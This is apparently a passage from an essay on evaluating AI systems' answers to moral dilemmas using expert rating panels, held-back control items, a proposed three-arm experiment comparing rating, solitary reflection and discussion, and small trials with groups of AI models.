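Suppose that 20 of the 60 answers are disputed in at least one panel under the classic RAND/UCLA rule, which counts an answer as disputed when three or more scores fall at each end of the scale. It makes sense to spend the meeting on these 20, because panelists seldom change their minds about the rest. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) reports an expert Delphi survey in which 29 of 48 items had reached consensus by the second round, and 87.8 percent of individual ratings stayed the same in the third.

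The evaluator should still keep five randomly chosen disputed answers out of the discussion and have everyone score them again. Some answers look disputed only because a few people made mistakes or were in a harsh mood, and those will tend to look less disputed the second time even without discussion. If the scores on these five answers converge as much as the scores on the other 15, the discussion probably contributed little to the agreement. Five answers allow only a rough check, but it takes almost no extra work.

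Each panel also discusses three answers on which everyone agreed, because a meeting limited to disputes would miss mistakes that everyone made. For example, the panelists may all have liked a reply's gentle tone and overlooked a line in the question that made the advice dangerous.

The 18 answers take six hours at 20 minutes each. The moderator sorts the disagreements by source, as described earlier, and nobody has to agree. Each panelist also gives 112 private ratings over the three questionnaires. If each rating takes four minutes and the list of reasons takes an hour and a half to read, a panelist spends about 15 hours in total. For 27 people that is 405 hours, or nearly seven hours per answer. That much time could be justified for a test set that many developers will use, but it is far too much for everyday grading.

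The last questionnaire, five weeks later, covers the 15 disputed answers that the panels discussed, the five held back from discussion, and the three on which everyone had agreed. The five are included because people change some of their answers without any discussion, as happened in the kidney study, and the evaluator needs to know how often this happens.

### Three answers that start out alike

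Here are one panel's scores for three of the answers. The first is the advice to the daughter. In the second, a man's dying mother keeps asking whether his estranged brother is coming. The brother has refused, and the AI system says it would be kind to tell her he is on his way. In the third, the system tells a man that he may stop visiting his father, who no longer recognizes him because of advanced dementia. After the members handed in their second private scores, the panel also agreed on a joint score for each answer, for comparison.

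| | Silence for now | The comforting lie | No more visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First private scores | 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 8 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7 |
| First mean (median) | 5.4 (6) | 4.9 (5) | 4.9 (5) |
| Second private scores | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 |
| Second mean (median) | 6.7 (7) | 4.8 (4) | 3.1 (3) |
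| Joint score | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Mean (median) five weeks later | 6.8 (7) | 4.8 (4) | 4.6 (4) |
| Second medians in the other two panels | 7 and 8 | 3 and 7 | 6 and 7 |
| What to record | Acceptable; the dispute was about assumed facts | Divided; members weigh honesty and comfort differently | Unsettled; the panels moved apart |

An evaluator who stopped at the first means would conclude that all three answers were mediocre.

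In the daughter's case, the low scorers had assumed that her father would die without settling his affairs. Someone pointed out that the system had told her to ask whether he would want to settle anything. The scores then rose, stayed higher for five weeks and ended close to those of the other panels. The second average is clearly better evidence than the first, and the joint score adds no further evidence.

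Discussion hardly changed anyone's view of the comforting lie. Four members think it is wrong to deceive a dying woman, and four think it would be cruel not to. The panel settled on a joint 6, a score that no member gave privately, and anyone who saw only the joint scores would think this answer nearly as good as the advice to the daughter. With two camps of about equal size, one or two people decide where the median falls, so the other panels' medians of 3 and 7 don't mean that those panels saw the case differently. The evaluator should report both camps and grade the systems on whatever both agree on. For example, all nine members might have written that a good reply would first suggest calling the brother again.

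The scores for the third answer would mislead an evaluator who ran only one panel and never followed up. A woman on one panel described how much she regretted no longer visiting her own mother, and that panel's scores fell sharply. Five weeks later they had mostly returned to their earlier level, and the other panels, which hadn't heard her story, had ended at 6 and 7. Her story may have swayed people only for the afternoon, or they may have forgotten a good argument. To find out, the evaluator could give a random half of the panelists a short reminder of the main arguments in the last questionnaire.

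### An experiment with three arms

These examples assume that a discussion can tell an evaluator something that the first average can't. Whether it usually does, and whether it is worth 15 hours of each panelist's time, is a question for an experiment. A lottery could divide 270 people into 30 groups of nine, with ten groups in each of three arms. Everyone would read the same briefing and score the 60 answers privately. After that, the arms would differ:

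- **Rate alone.** The groups do nothing more, and the evaluator averages their first scores.
- **Reflect alone.** Each person gets the list of reasons, spends six hours alone with the disputed answers, and scores them again.
- **Discuss.** Each person gets the same list, attends a six-hour meeting about the same answers, and then scores them again privately.

The evaluator would then test which arm best predicts what other people think after careful reflection. A few hundred new raters who took no part in the groups would study a balanced briefing, score the answers privately, and score them again some weeks later. For each answer, the evaluator would square the difference between a group's mean and the new raters' mean from the second scoring, then average the squares for each arm. If the new raters are divided over an answer, a group should get credit for predicting the size of each camp,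 since no mean can describe both.

No group could predict the fresh people's scores perfectly, because those scores contain noise too. Splitting the fresh people randomly into two halves and using one half's scores to predict the other's would show roughly how good a prediction could be.

### Why thinking time needs its own arm

Without the middle arm, better results from discussion might only show that six hours of thought are better than none. Both American trials of public deliberation have this problem. Carman and colleagues tested four methods that took between two and 20 hours, while the comparison group had one hour of reading at home. Scores on a knowledge test rose by 17.2 percentage points in the 20-hour method and 8.1 points in the reading group. Time can't be the whole explanation, because the two-hour method produced a larger gain (12.5 points) than the five-hour and six-hour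 methods. But no group spent two hours or more just reading, so the trial can't show how much people would have learned in that time without talking.

The trial on dementia research compared a day-long session with mailed slides. *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2013) reports that people assigned to the session became more willing to join such research themselves, in all four of the studies described to them, and that the change lasted a month. People who were mailed the experts' annotated slides showed no such change, though some of them may have put the slides aside after five minutes.

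A newer experiment gave everyone the same amount of time before a discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, put 1,173 people into groups of three to discuss an American policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, each person spent seven minutes watching an unrelated video, writing down their thoughts, or answering questions from a chatbot that was told to stay neutral. Here is how far the average person's opinion moved on a seven-point scale:

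| | Video | Writing | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| From start to finish | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The total change was about the same in all three conditions, but more of it came before the discussion for chatbot users. Some of the change that a meeting seems to cause might therefore happen without one if people had help thinking first. But every group went on to a discussion, so the experiment can't show what answers people would have reached through reflection alone. Even the video group changed their answers a little before the discussion, which is another sign that answers vary for reasons that don't matter to an evaluator.

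Writing alone also left people with slightly more extreme opinions than watching the video did. Someone who thinks alone may mostly collect arguments for what they already believe. The people in the reflection arm should therefore use their six hours to work through the list of other people's reasons as well as their own.

### Whose later views to predict

A cheaper experiment would use only the panel's own members and test whether their average from before or after the meeting better predicts what they think five weeks later. But this would unfairly favor discussion, because the meeting changes both the later average and the views it is supposed to predict.

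Suppose a persuasive speaker moves a panel's average rating of an answer from 5 to 3, and the average is still 3 after five weeks. The same answer averages 6 among well-informed people who never heard the speaker.

| | Score | Distance from the panel's own later average (3) | Distance from the fresh people's average (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before the meeting | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Average after the meeting | 3 | 0 | 3 |

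After the meeting, the prediction matched the panel's own later views perfectly but matched the fresh people's views less well than before. Any lasting influence would produce a match with the panel's later views, whether it came from a good argument or a biased briefing. The day-long session on dementia research would produce such a match too, but this can't show that the session brought people closer to what others would think after reflection.

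The same problem affects some definitions of reflective endorsement. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines it as how far a person still supports a course of events when judging it by the preferences they have at the end. If the course of events changed those preferences, it also changed the standard by which the person judges it.

Using fresh people removes the direct link between the meeting and the standard, but they aren't neutral either. Their briefing has to come from outside the experiment, ideally from advocates of each side, because a briefing based on the panels' discussions would give the discussion arm an advantage. If the fresh people think alone, their views may also end up closest to those of the reflection arm because both groups reflected alone. Half of them should therefore talk the questions over with people of their own choosing before they score the answers. If the discussion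 arm best predicts the scores of one half and the reflection arm best predicts those of the other, the evaluator can't call either method the better proxy without first deciding which kind of reflection matters.

### Trial runs with AI models

Groups of AI models are a cheap way to try out parts of this experiment, although the results may not carry over to people. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) used a similar outside standard, human reviewers' verdicts on papers. Groups of three models rated the papers separately and then agreed on a joint rating. Across 600 groups, the joint ratings predicted the reviewers' verdicts somewhat better than the average of the same models' first ratings did. The models may have gained from one another's arguments or from working on each paper for longer.

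Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 true or false background beliefs, then had them judge a debate about a factual claim and confer in groups of three. When the groups had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. Accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven that drew on different models and didn't have to agree. Whether conferring helps may therefore depend on who is in the group and whether its members have to agree. A human experiment should keep both the same across all its discussion groups.

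The missing arm would be easy to add with models. In the moral-dilemma experiment by Keshmirian and colleagues, for example, one copy of a model could write about a case alone for six rounds, as the groups did together, and then rate it. That would show how much of the groups' shift toward accepting harm came from the extra writing.
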